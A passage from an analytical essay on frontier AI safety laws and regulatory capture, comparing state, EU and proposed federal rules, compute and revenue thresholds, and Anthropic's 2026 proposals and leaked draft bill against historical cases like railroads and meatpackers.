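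| Law or bill | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that cost over $100 million | Shutdown ability, safety plan, no release at unreasonable risk, yearly audit | A percentage of computing cost |
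| California SB 53 | Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP; most duties need $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents in 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same, but report incidents in 72 hours; register and pay fees | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as New York, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
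| Massachusetts (pending) | Large frontier developers | In the Senate version, independent tests of models | Not final |

The three state laws probably place their full duties on no more than ten American companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that Illinois's law is likely to affect. An exact count is difficult because developers often keep their computing totals secret, but Illinois will have to publish a list of those that register. The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP covers at least as many of the developers that sell in Europe, since any model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP also exceeds it. The Massachusetts bill and SB 1047 are not currently in force.

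### Who supported the laws

Companies and investors took different sides from one law to the next, and some changed their positions.

| Law or bill | In favor | Opposed or critical |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed its code of practice in 2025 | OpenAI lobbied in 2022 for lighter duties; Meta refused to sign the code |
| SB 1047 | Elon Musk; Anthropic, with reservations, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz |
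| SB 53 | Anthropic | Technology trade groups; OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead |
| RAISE Act | OpenAI and Anthropic, when Hochul signed it | Leading the Future, a political group that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president fund |
| SB 315 | OpenAI and Anthropic | American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, and trade groups |
| Massachusetts | No major developer prominently | OpenAI; two technology trade groups |

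OpenAI warned that the Massachusetts proposal would cause confusion (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). The trade groups CCIA and SIIA (2026) objected that the audits in an earlier version would be difficult in practice. OpenAI had endorsed the audits in Illinois, but it evidently does not welcome every state law that applies only to large developers.

A group backed by Andreessen Horowitz fought SB 315, although nearly all of the many startups the firm invests in would be exempt. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill even though they would have to comply with it. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* inferred that the two companies did not expect compliance to be onerous. The Illinois House passed the bill 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

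An arm of Leading the Future announced its support for SB 315 only after the bill had passed. Like the advertisements the big packers bought after the 1906 Act, the announcement is weak evidence of what the group wanted beforehand.

### Why a threshold reverses the usual prediction

Fixed compliance costs usually burden small firms more than large ones, but a threshold exempts the smaller firms. If a framework, an audit and the staff to manage them cost $10 million a year, only developers above the threshold pay it, and a startup below it can undercut them a little more easily.

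A large company that cares only about profit should therefore oppose such a law, as OpenAI opposed SB 1047. The simplest explanation for OpenAI's support of SB 315 is that the law requires little new work from it. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently. A company that already publishes a framework has little left to do, while a rival of the same size that does not publish one has to catch up.

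This is still a way to raise rivals' costs, but the rivals are other large developers. The meatpackers' spokesman similarly complained in 1906 that some of his competitors had no inspection costs. The public may also gain, because officials have reason to question a developer that says little about its risks. Such support is therefore not enough to show regulatory capture.

Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, according to Transformer. A $1 million fine would be about 0.002% of that, while the EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $1.4 billion. This difference may be one reason a developer fears one law more than another.

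Legislators had also removed some provisions that developers disliked. According to a California Assembly analysis, an early draft of SB 53 required outside audits from 2030, but the final law did not. New York also dropped its audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois then required audits, with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the three states revived SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, a ban that could have cost a developer far more than an audit.

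Investors in startups have a reason to object to these laws even though their companies are exempt today. SB 53 says that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary. An investor who expects to hold a company for ten years has to consider how the law might change in that time. Andreessen Horowitz might also oppose the laws because it hopes its startups will grow large enough to be covered by them.

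### The jump in costs at the line

A revenue threshold imposes a whole set of duties at once. With the same $10 million compliance cost, a company that keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar of revenue as profit would gain $400,000 in profit by growing from $499 million to $501 million, but would take on $10 million in costs. It would need about $550 million in revenue to earn as much profit as it did just below the threshold.

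A company whose revenue doubles every year grows from $500 million to $550 million in about seven weeks, so the jump would hardly affect its plans. But a company whose growth has stalled near the line might hold back or sell itself to a larger developer, which is the outcome Gans feared from licensing. Selling would not avoid the duties, because the laws count affiliates' revenue, but the buyer would already have a compliance department. A sliding scale, like the one that gave small refiners larger shares of the old oil quotas, would remove the jump.

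The fees in New York and Illinois could have a similar effect. Both laws divide the cost of administration among large developers in "pro rata" shares. If a regulator spends $6 million a year and divides it equally among six companies, each pays $1 million. If a seventh company joined, each would pay about $857,000, and a newcomer with $510 million in revenue would pay as much as a company with $40 billion. Setting shares in proportion to revenue would avoid this.

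Auditors could be a more serious bottleneck. Illinois requires them to have access to experts in the safety of frontier models, and few people have that experience. An early draft of SB 53 set 2030 as the start date for audits to give the auditing industry time to grow. If the leading developers hire most of the qualified firms on long contracts, a new developer might struggle to find one within the 90 days Illinois allows.

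Small meatpackers lost their customers in other states because of the shortage of federal inspectors after 1906. An AI developer without an auditor could still release its model, but would risk a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation. That would be a much lower barrier than the packers faced, unless a later law made the audit a condition of release.

### Costs for firms that build on other companies' models

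Most AI startups buy access to another company's frontier model and build a product around it instead of training their own. The state laws impose no duties on these startups, but some of the cost of compliance may still reach them.

Compliance costs are unlikely to affect startups much through the prices they pay for access to frontier models. A developer with $10 billion in sales could cover a $10 million compliance bill by raising prices 0.1%, which would add $1,000 to the bill of a startup that spends $1 million a year on access.

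Contracts could matter more. The law firm Thompson Coburn expects Illinois's law to make disclosures and use restrictions standard in agreements between developers and business customers. It also advises customers to check developers' audit summaries and incident reports when reviewing suppliers. That work is a fixed cost, so it burdens the smallest customers most. Some developers also sell products that compete with their customers', so a restriction written for safety could also benefit those developers commercially.

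SB 1047 would have affected these firms more directly. A company that modified a covered model would have become responsible for it as a developer only if the modification used at least 3×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Below that threshold, the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not cause catastrophic harm, which would have given it good reason to limit what customers could change or to keep the model private. The bill's supporters responded in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that most startups would have little or nothing new to do, and that developers could still release models openly after testing them. Even if both claims are true, startups could still have had fewer open models to work with.

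California and New York avoided part of this problem. They count all the computing that went into a model, including the original training, but they define a frontier developer as one that itself used enough computing to reach the threshold. A startup that uses a small amount of computing to adapt a huge open model should therefore stay outside the law. Illinois left out this wording, so a startup there has less protection if a regulator reads the law broadly. The risk is small for now because the fines apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

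### How cheaper computing moves a fixed line

A threshold in FLOP stays the same while the cost of reaching it falls. A chip that can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second spends part of its time waiting for data. If it averages half that speed, a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, which cost about $11 million at $2 an hour. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs about $111 million.

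The result depends heavily on the chip and its hourly price. A newer chip may cost twice as much per hour but do four times as much work, which halves the total cost.

| Average speed of one chip | Price per hour | Cost of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Cost of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second | $4 | $22 million | $222 million |
| 5×10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second | $2 | $11 million | $111 million |
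| 5×10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second | $1 | $5.6 million | $56 million |
| 2×10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second | $4 | $5.6 million | $56 million |
| 2×10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second | $2 | $2.8 million | $28 million |

These figures cover only the final training run. Salaries, data and failed experiments can cost much more.

Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, projected that the cost of a 10<sup>26</sup> run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, or about 28% a year. At that rate, the cost of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the $2 example would fall from $11 million to about $2.2 million in five years. A startup that could spend $5 million on a training run would cross the EU's threshold after about two and a half years and the state laws' threshold after nearly ten. Raising a threshold tenfold therefore delays the problem by about seven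 years.

SB 1047 addressed this with a cost test. At the speed in the first three rows, a 10<sup>26</sup> run costs less than $100 million once the price of a chip falls below $1.80 an hour, and the bill would not have covered the resulting model. The bill also raised the dollar figure with inflation, so rising prices alone would never have brought a startup with a small budget under it. But in his veto message, Newsom warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

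Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is why Anderljung and colleagues wanted to refine the compute threshold over time. A fixed threshold can catch startups with ordinary models while missing dangerous models trained with less compute.

Legislators expected the thresholds to need revision. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the state's definitions so that they still apply to developers at the frontier, but only the legislature can change them. The EU gave the European Commission power to change its 10<sup>25</sup> compute threshold, which is quicker but also gives companies an official to lobby. None of the three states adjusts its $500 million revenue threshold for inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year, it will be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years.

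### Sacks's objection and the revenue gate

In October 2026, Sacks attacked a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill treated models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as frontier models. He conceded that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies," but predicted that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley," as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

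The cost figures support his argument if a law uses only a compute threshold. A well-funded startup can already afford an $11 million training run, and thousands of companies could afford one that cost $2 million. Adding a revenue threshold changes the result. Anthropic's June framework uses the same compute threshold but also requires $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Four hypothetical companies illustrate the difference.

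| Company | 10<sup>25</sup> line alone | State laws | Anthropic's June framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with $20 million in revenue and a $30 million research budget; trains at 2×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| New lab with $50 million in revenue and a $2 billion research budget; trains at 2×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Covered | Short reports, no fines | Covered |
| Retailer with $30 billion in revenue, none from AI, and a $100 million AI budget; trains at 2×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
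| Leading developer with $40 billion in AI revenue; trains at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The new lab in the second row is the kind of competitor that incumbents have most reason to fear. The state laws barely regulate it until it has customers, which is good for competition but means that a company could train a very powerful model under few obligations. Anthropic's research test would cover such a company before it had customers. The test would also impose costs on a new competitor before it had much income, though these would be small relative to its research budget.

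Sacks's word "eventually" raises the question of how the thresholds will work as compute gets cheaper. If 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP costs $2 million in a few years, the compute threshold will exclude hardly anyone, and the revenue threshold will almost entirely determine which companies are covered. By then, many ordinary software companies that are neither startups nor frontier developers might earn $500 million from products with AI in them. The retailer would also lose its exemption under the state laws if it trained a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, because those laws count revenue of every kind. The revenue threshold protects small companies well, but protecting larger companies far behind the frontier would require a threshold that rises with the frontier.

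### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball, who joined the White House science office in 2025, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argue that a law should apply to companies based on what they spend, not on any feature of their models. They call this "entity-based" regulation. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one.

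Critics of compute thresholds mainly complain that officials can no longer judge well enough what a model can do from its training compute. Shortly after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers by using more computing time on each one. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly would not have met the bill's threshold. Several small models working together might also be as dangerous as one large model.

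Compute is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed run, or keep training a model after release. A law has to specify which of these count toward the total. States could set different rules, so a model might be covered in one state and exempt in another. Developers would have a reason to stop just below the threshold, and regulators would have to investigate their training methods to detect this.

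Some risks come from how a company operates rather than from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A pill, by contrast, doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. American law accordingly regulates banks largely as firms and drugs largely as products.

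Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger of $1 billion in research spending would treat the four companies in the table as Anthropic's framework does. Unlike that framework, it would also cover a company that spends $1 billion on many small models and never trains one above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Their rule also solves most of the drift problem, because cheaper chips do not raise a company's research budget. A startup that crosses the FLOP threshold by accident stays exempt until its research spending reaches $1 billion.

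A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already deal with this tactic in banking and labor law, and that it would be obvious in an industry with so few firms. They accept that regulating large firms would not be enough if dangerous models from small companies became common, and they admit that they have no very good answer to that problem. They suggest strengthening hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure against attack.

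Stigler's followers would also object that an agency overseeing five to ten companies will get most of its information and many of its experts from them. In New York and Illinois, the companies will also fund its operations. Because they can't legally withhold the fees, this dependence is weaker than the ICC's eventual dependence on political support. But Huntington traced the ICC's decline partly to the loss of its other supporters, and a regulator whose rules exempt almost every business has few other businesses with a reason to defend it.

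## Anthropic's 2026 proposals and the federal bills around them

Anthropic agreed that frontier rules should cover only a handful of companies. In 2026 it described the requirements it wanted for those companies in a public framework, three essays by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a confidential draft bill that leaked in October. Sacks thought the bill would eventually burden most of Silicon Valley, while people who had campaigned for AI safety laws thought it was too weak.

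### The June framework

Until 2026 Anthropic had asked for little more than disclosure, and Amodei explained why in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take, so a detailed law would probably have required the wrong things. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. He wrote that a fixed list of requirements could easily put 95% of the compliance effort into measures that turned out to matter very little. He was writing about safety, but such requirements also affect competition, because a rule that costs a lot and prevents little harm burdens rivals without helping the public.

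Amodei thought the case for binding rules had become clear by June, mainly because Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how dangerous AI could be to computer security. He now wanted AI companies regulated like aircraft makers, with mandatory outside testing and government power to block or reverse a release. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of plane until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design. That is licensing by the definition used here, so the comparison suggests a stricter system than the one Anthropic later proposed.

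Anthropic (2026) gave the details in the *Advanced AI Framework*, published with the essay. Its $500 million revenue threshold would rise with inflation, unlike the one in the state laws. A government agency would review that figure, the compute threshold and the $1 billion research test at least once a year. Anthropic suggested that the law might eventually need a threshold based on what models can do.

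Covered developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of an AI system, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a summary of the results, report on their overall risks every six months, and certify every year that they were following their own safety framework. Within six months of the law's passage, they would have to engage an outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would read the unredacted reports, have access to the strongest models, and publish its own judgment of the risks.

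Anthropic expected some developers to shop for lenient evaluators. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and perhaps license them, assign the best ones at random, and arrange for a common fund to pay them. Random assignment would also ease the shortage of auditors that a newcomer might face under the Illinois law.

The framework left open how the government should stop a dangerous model. An agency might fine the developer, forbid it to release more models until it corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also listed ways to limit that power, such as making the agency go to court, or letting it act only when an evaluation was missing, was inadequate, or had found a significant risk. The framework does not require developers to wait for approval, so Anthropic was asking for a power to block models rather than a licensing system.

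One clause gives more support to Anthropic's critics. It would give covered developers official channels for reporting "distillation attacks" to the agency and to one another. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, which lets a company with little money copy much of what a leader spent heavily to build. The copies may lack the original's safeguards, so there is a good safety reason for the clause. But it would also give the largest companies, and not smaller ones, a legal way to act together against one of the cheapest methods of catching up.

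Covered developers would also have to protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. That duty is hard to apply to a company that publishes its weights for anyone to download. The framework does not forbid publishing weights, so a regulator would have to decide how the duty applies to open models.

### The order of 12 June

That month the government showed that it could already stop a model. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April but kept it from the public, partly because it considered the model too dangerous. On 9 June it released a version of Mythos, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Three days later the Commerce Department, which administers American export controls, forced two of Anthropic's top models offline, according to the *Miami Herald*.

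Congress had never required a permit to release an AI model, but the order worked as a licence because Anthropic now could not offer those two models against the department's wishes. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the government's method ad hoc and thought it had damaged relations with American allies and the reputation of American technology.

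The government's order burdened Anthropic, an incumbent, and its rivals stood to gain any customers who switched. An agency controlled by the leading companies would be unlikely to treat one of them this way. The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the company had sued over the label in March. Yet on 18 June, within a week of the order, the White House and Anthropic began drafting a shared framework on AI risk.

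These events gave Anthropic a reason, largely unrelated to keeping out competitors, to want a statute. A law with defined tests and a right to go to court would protect the company from officials who could otherwise act as they pleased. In Kolko's account, the railroads preferred Congress to the states for a similar reason.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan had released their draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would formally establish CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards center, and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Large developers would have to write and follow a plan for managing risks before releasing new models, and report serious incidents to the center. These duties would apply to companies that had trained the most powerful models and had more than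 $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Taxpayers would fund the center, whereas New York and Illinois charge developers for their regulators' costs.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) highlighted the clause that caused most of the argument. For three years, states could regulate how people used AI within their borders but not how companies built it. In an article summarized in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors argued that the risks cross state lines and that protection should not depend on a person's zip code.

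Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. But he concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) that it would do more harm than good as written because it would displace so many state laws.

The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois already apply to almost no startups, so most of the savings from replacing them would go to the five or ten largest developers. Supporters of preemption often present it as relief for startups, but startups would gain mainly from the bar on future state laws, some of which might have had lower thresholds.

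People in those three states would not necessarily be less safe at first, since the federal draft required audits twice a year and Illinois requires one. But their own legislatures could no longer go further. The three-year limit makes the clause less likely than a permanent ban to entrench anyone, because the states would regain their power unless Congress acted again. Still, three years is a long time in this industry. The best model available three years before the draft appeared was GPT-4.

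### Slowing the frontier

In September Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which prompted Sacks's remark about a cartel. He summarized it two months later in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed that companies first admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Democratic governments and the industry would then jointly control the pace of AI, and the United States would seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and had begun working with them by November.

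In the November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on "recursive self-improvement", and a government power to hold back development that was too dangerous. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then build better ones still.

Embedded evaluators would cost a large developer little money, but they might be hard to find. Anthropic started with six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. If ten developers each needed six, the law would require sixty specialists who understood the most advanced models and did not work for a developer. The developers that hired first would have an advantage. An evaluator who worked at several companies would also learn when each planned to release its next model, which rivals in a pool would want to know. The June framework's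 confidentiality rules for evaluators address part of this problem.

The speed limit is harder to judge because its effect on competition depends on a detail that Amodei did not settle in his outline. He suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Suppose the wait is 75 days, and one company finishes such a model three months before its closest rival finishes an equally strong one.

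| Who has to wait | Leader can use its model | Rival can use its model | Leader's remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 0 | Day 90 | 90 days |
| Every company, after each much stronger model of its own | Day 75 | Day 165 | 90 days |
| Only a company whose model is stronger than all existing ones | Day 75 | Day 90 | 15 days |

If every company has to wait, the leader keeps its whole advantage because no rival can hurry to catch up, but if only companies at the very front have to wait, the leader loses most of it. A company that wanted protection would ask for a rule that makes everyone wait, so the rule's eventual wording will be better evidence of Anthropic's motives than the essay is. Either rule would delay better products for customers.

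A company that slowed down on its own, as Sacks advised, would lose ground to its competitors, just as a railroad that stopped cutting rates lost freight to the lines that kept cutting. The railroads and the AI developers therefore both wanted a rule that would bind their rivals as well as themselves. But keeping freight rates up took money from shippers, while slowing AI might prevent a disaster. If that danger is imaginary, Sacks's word "cartel" fairly describes an agreed slowdown.

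### The leaked bill

On 16 October, between the two essays, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The 37-page text did not mention the company and still had blanks for the fines (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, soon acknowledged the draft.

A company's private draft of a law shows what it wants from Congress better than an essay written for the public does. Carney had argued that big companies create the rules they live under, and evidence for that view has to come from how laws are drafted. Here a regulated company had written the text, but the draft had no sponsor in Congress and had not been introduced.

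The Commerce Department would regulate models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, with a $500 million revenue test. Outside evaluators would grade the developers' models every 180 days, compared with once a year in Illinois. The evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent danger to it within 72 hours. A developer could pay its own evaluator if the payment did not depend on the result, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

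The evaluators would not need licences. They could vouch for their own qualifications, and the department would have no power to set standards for them. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, quoted Bullock's prediction that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. If one evaluator charges $2 million and asks difficult questions for two months, while another charges $200,000 and finishes in a week, a developer in a hurry will hire the second. Anthropic had described this danger in June and suggested remedies, but the draft let developers pay unvetted evaluators.

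This clause would keep hardly anyone out. Newcomers could more easily afford cheap audits, and new auditing firms could enter freely. If the audits missed something, the harm would fall on the public. The clause therefore fits Stigler's account of barriers to entry much less well than it fits Carpenter and Moss's observation that industries often want weaker regulation.

To block a model, the department would have to persuade a single federal court in Washington, which could at first suspend the model for 45 days. The department would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer,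 its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

Such a case would depend heavily on the word "imminent." If a model had a 10% chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people at some point in the next two years, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths, but a judge could reasonably find that the harm was not imminent. A model that was about to help an attacker kill 60 people would easily meet the test.

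A suspension would do the most damage to a company with one product. If a developer earned $600 million a year from a single model, 45 days offline would cost it about $74 million. A developer with several models could keep selling an older one. Suspension is one of the few parts of the draft that would favor the largest companies over slightly smaller ones, but only when a model was dangerous enough to stop.

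The draft would also have displaced state laws on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, while leaving in place their laws on children, privacy and consumer protection. In most respects this resembled the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July from their June draft. But Anthropic's text would have gone further by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought Anthropic's text would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it was under existing law. Hashim agreed, although he preferred Anthropic's text to the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research.

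| | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's leaked draft | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the developer | Qualified outside evaluators, perhaps licensed | Evaluators who certify themselves | Licensed private auditors |
| Blocking a model | Several options, with or without a court | One federal court, for 45 days at first | No veto over releases |
| State safety laws | Stay unless a federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Displaced on disclosure, evaluation, incident reports and suspending models | No state rules on building models for three years |

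### Anthropic's retreat

Cimino explained that a few congressional offices had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, he conceded something on each of the main complaints. He promised to revise the preemption language, which he called "not precise enough," to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down. He defended the use of a court but agreed that the test must not be so strict that the government could never use its power. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion had come from California law, and he thought it was probably time to reconsider them.

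Cimino compared the blocking power to emergency orders in workplace safety. Mowshowitz objected that losing control of an AI system could be permanent, so the government should stop the model first and argue about it afterwards. He pointed out that workplace regulators can already get a temporary court order without warning the employer. He also worried that the evaluator a developer had picked might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

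On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the draft, and that his staff had gone beyond their task by turning a set of ideas into what looked like a complete bill, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also admitted that the language on preemption was too broad. His account makes the draft weaker evidence of what he personally wanted, but it is still good evidence of what Anthropic was asking for, because the people who deal with Congress on its behalf were circulating it.

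Amodei's full post appeared in Chinese translation in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He repeated his support for the five principles but, in a substantial change from the October text, wrote that federal law should serve mainly as a floor, which states could exceed. A federal floor would do little for a company trying to escape strict state laws, since it would still have to comply with them. If Anthropic backs a bill with such a floor, it will give up the advantage that the railroads, in Kolko's account, sought from federal regulation.

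Events besides the backlash may have pushed the company in this direction. In November voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January, and Democratic leaders have joined the calls for an AI bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The packers also became more agreeable about inspection once a law was certain to pass. The September draft was aimed at a Republican Congress and may have been a compromise, as Cimino suggested when he wrote that it did not include everything Anthropic wanted.

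Anthropic's influence on the Senate is harder to assess. In September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a Senate bill as the most likely route to action that year, though senators disagreed about how far it should go. In late October, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report, based on unnamed sources, that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. If that is right, Anthropic had a great deal of power for a regulated business, since it could delay a bill that senators from both parties had nearly agreed on. But the delay alone doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted stricter or looser rules.

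### Sacks, the safety advocates and Anthropic's defence

The revenue and research tests exempt smaller companies, which resolves most of Sacks's complaint about fixed costs, though the complaint still applies to companies just large enough to be covered. The clauses on distillation and on the supply of evaluators in Anthropic's own documents raise more serious questions about competition than the cost of paperwork does.

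His objection also has some support among conservatives. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a *National Review* article, that the November proposals had been received coolly outside Anthropic. People on social media have also worried that Anthropic's strategy would disadvantage open-source competitors. The June framework gives them some reason to worry, because its duty to protect weights and its power to restrict models already in use both depend on the developer keeping control of the model.

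Critics such as Noah, who favor regulation but don't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it, could find better evidence in the leaked bill. A company asked to describe its own regulator wrote a rule under which developers could pay unlicensed evaluators, the government would carry a heavy burden of proof, and the states could not step in. That is enough for the critics' case, even without proof that the company was trying to keep anyone out. Hashim saw Anthropic's business interests winning out over its concern for safety. He also thought the company wrote the text to protect itself after the executive branch had treated it capriciously.

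Sacks's and Hashim's complaints are nearly opposites, since a law can't easily be both too strict on the industry and too lenient on Anthropic. They can both be right only about different clauses. The requirement for regular evaluations adds a cost for any company that reaches the frontier, while the rules on blocking models and choosing evaluators are lenient on every covered company, including the newest. Hashim's complaint has more support in the text of the bill. It also fits the definition of capture, because a weak law can serve an industry at the public's expense.

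Anthropic's defence, as Amodei wrote in November, is that it has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. For example, it kept Mythos from the public from April to June, when it could presumably have sold access. In February it also gave $20 million to a group supporting candidates who favor AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). However, political spending can serve a company's interests as well as its beliefs.

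These sacrifices are reasonable evidence that Amodei's fears are sincere, because a company that did not believe its own warnings would have had little reason to delay its best product. They are much weaker evidence for the merits of the laws Anthropic proposes. In Yandle's terms, a company can be both a Baptist and a bootlegger, since even a sincere company will often believe that the rules that suit it are sensible.

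Amodei recognizes the danger in general. In his June essay he described the Gilded Age, the era of the railroads and the packers, as a time when companies grew powerful enough to capture the state, and he wrote that neither companies nor governments could safely be entrusted with AI entirely. He cited as one safeguard Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. The trust may do that, but it has no duty to protect Anthropic's competitors.

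Anthropic's shares rose sharply on 30 November, the day the second essay appeared, as Nitzberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*. Shares rise for many reasons, and no bill backed the proposals that day. The rise is therefore much weaker evidence that investors thought Amodei's plan would be profitable than the railroads' share prices are of what investors expected from the law Congress passed in 1887.

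## How entrenchment by a safety rule could be detected

Entrenchment is an effect on competitors, so most of the evidence for it is how many competitors start up, how many close, and how much business the largest firms hold after the rule takes effect. Researchers can measure all this without knowing why executives backed the rule. Capture is harder to establish because it also requires showing that the rule left the public worse off.

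### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for anyone who claims that an industry captured a regulation. The claimant must describe the public interest precisely enough for others to dispute it, give evidence that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. An industry's motive is a reason to investigate but does not prove capture.

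Carpenter (2013) argues in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that a match between an agency's decisions and an industry's wishes is weak evidence of capture, because the industry's interest may coincide with the public's on that issue, or the agency may be responding to voters who agree with the industry. Few cases satisfy all three requirements. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new trunk airlines out for decades, comes closest in American history, but even there they found it hard to prove that the airlines had caused the policy.

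Newman uses a two-part test in his study of the meatpackers. Before the law, an interest group must have lobbied to benefit itself. After the law, the group must have gained and the public must have lost. This test is easier to meet than Carpenter and Moss's standard because it does not require proof that the lobbying changed the law.

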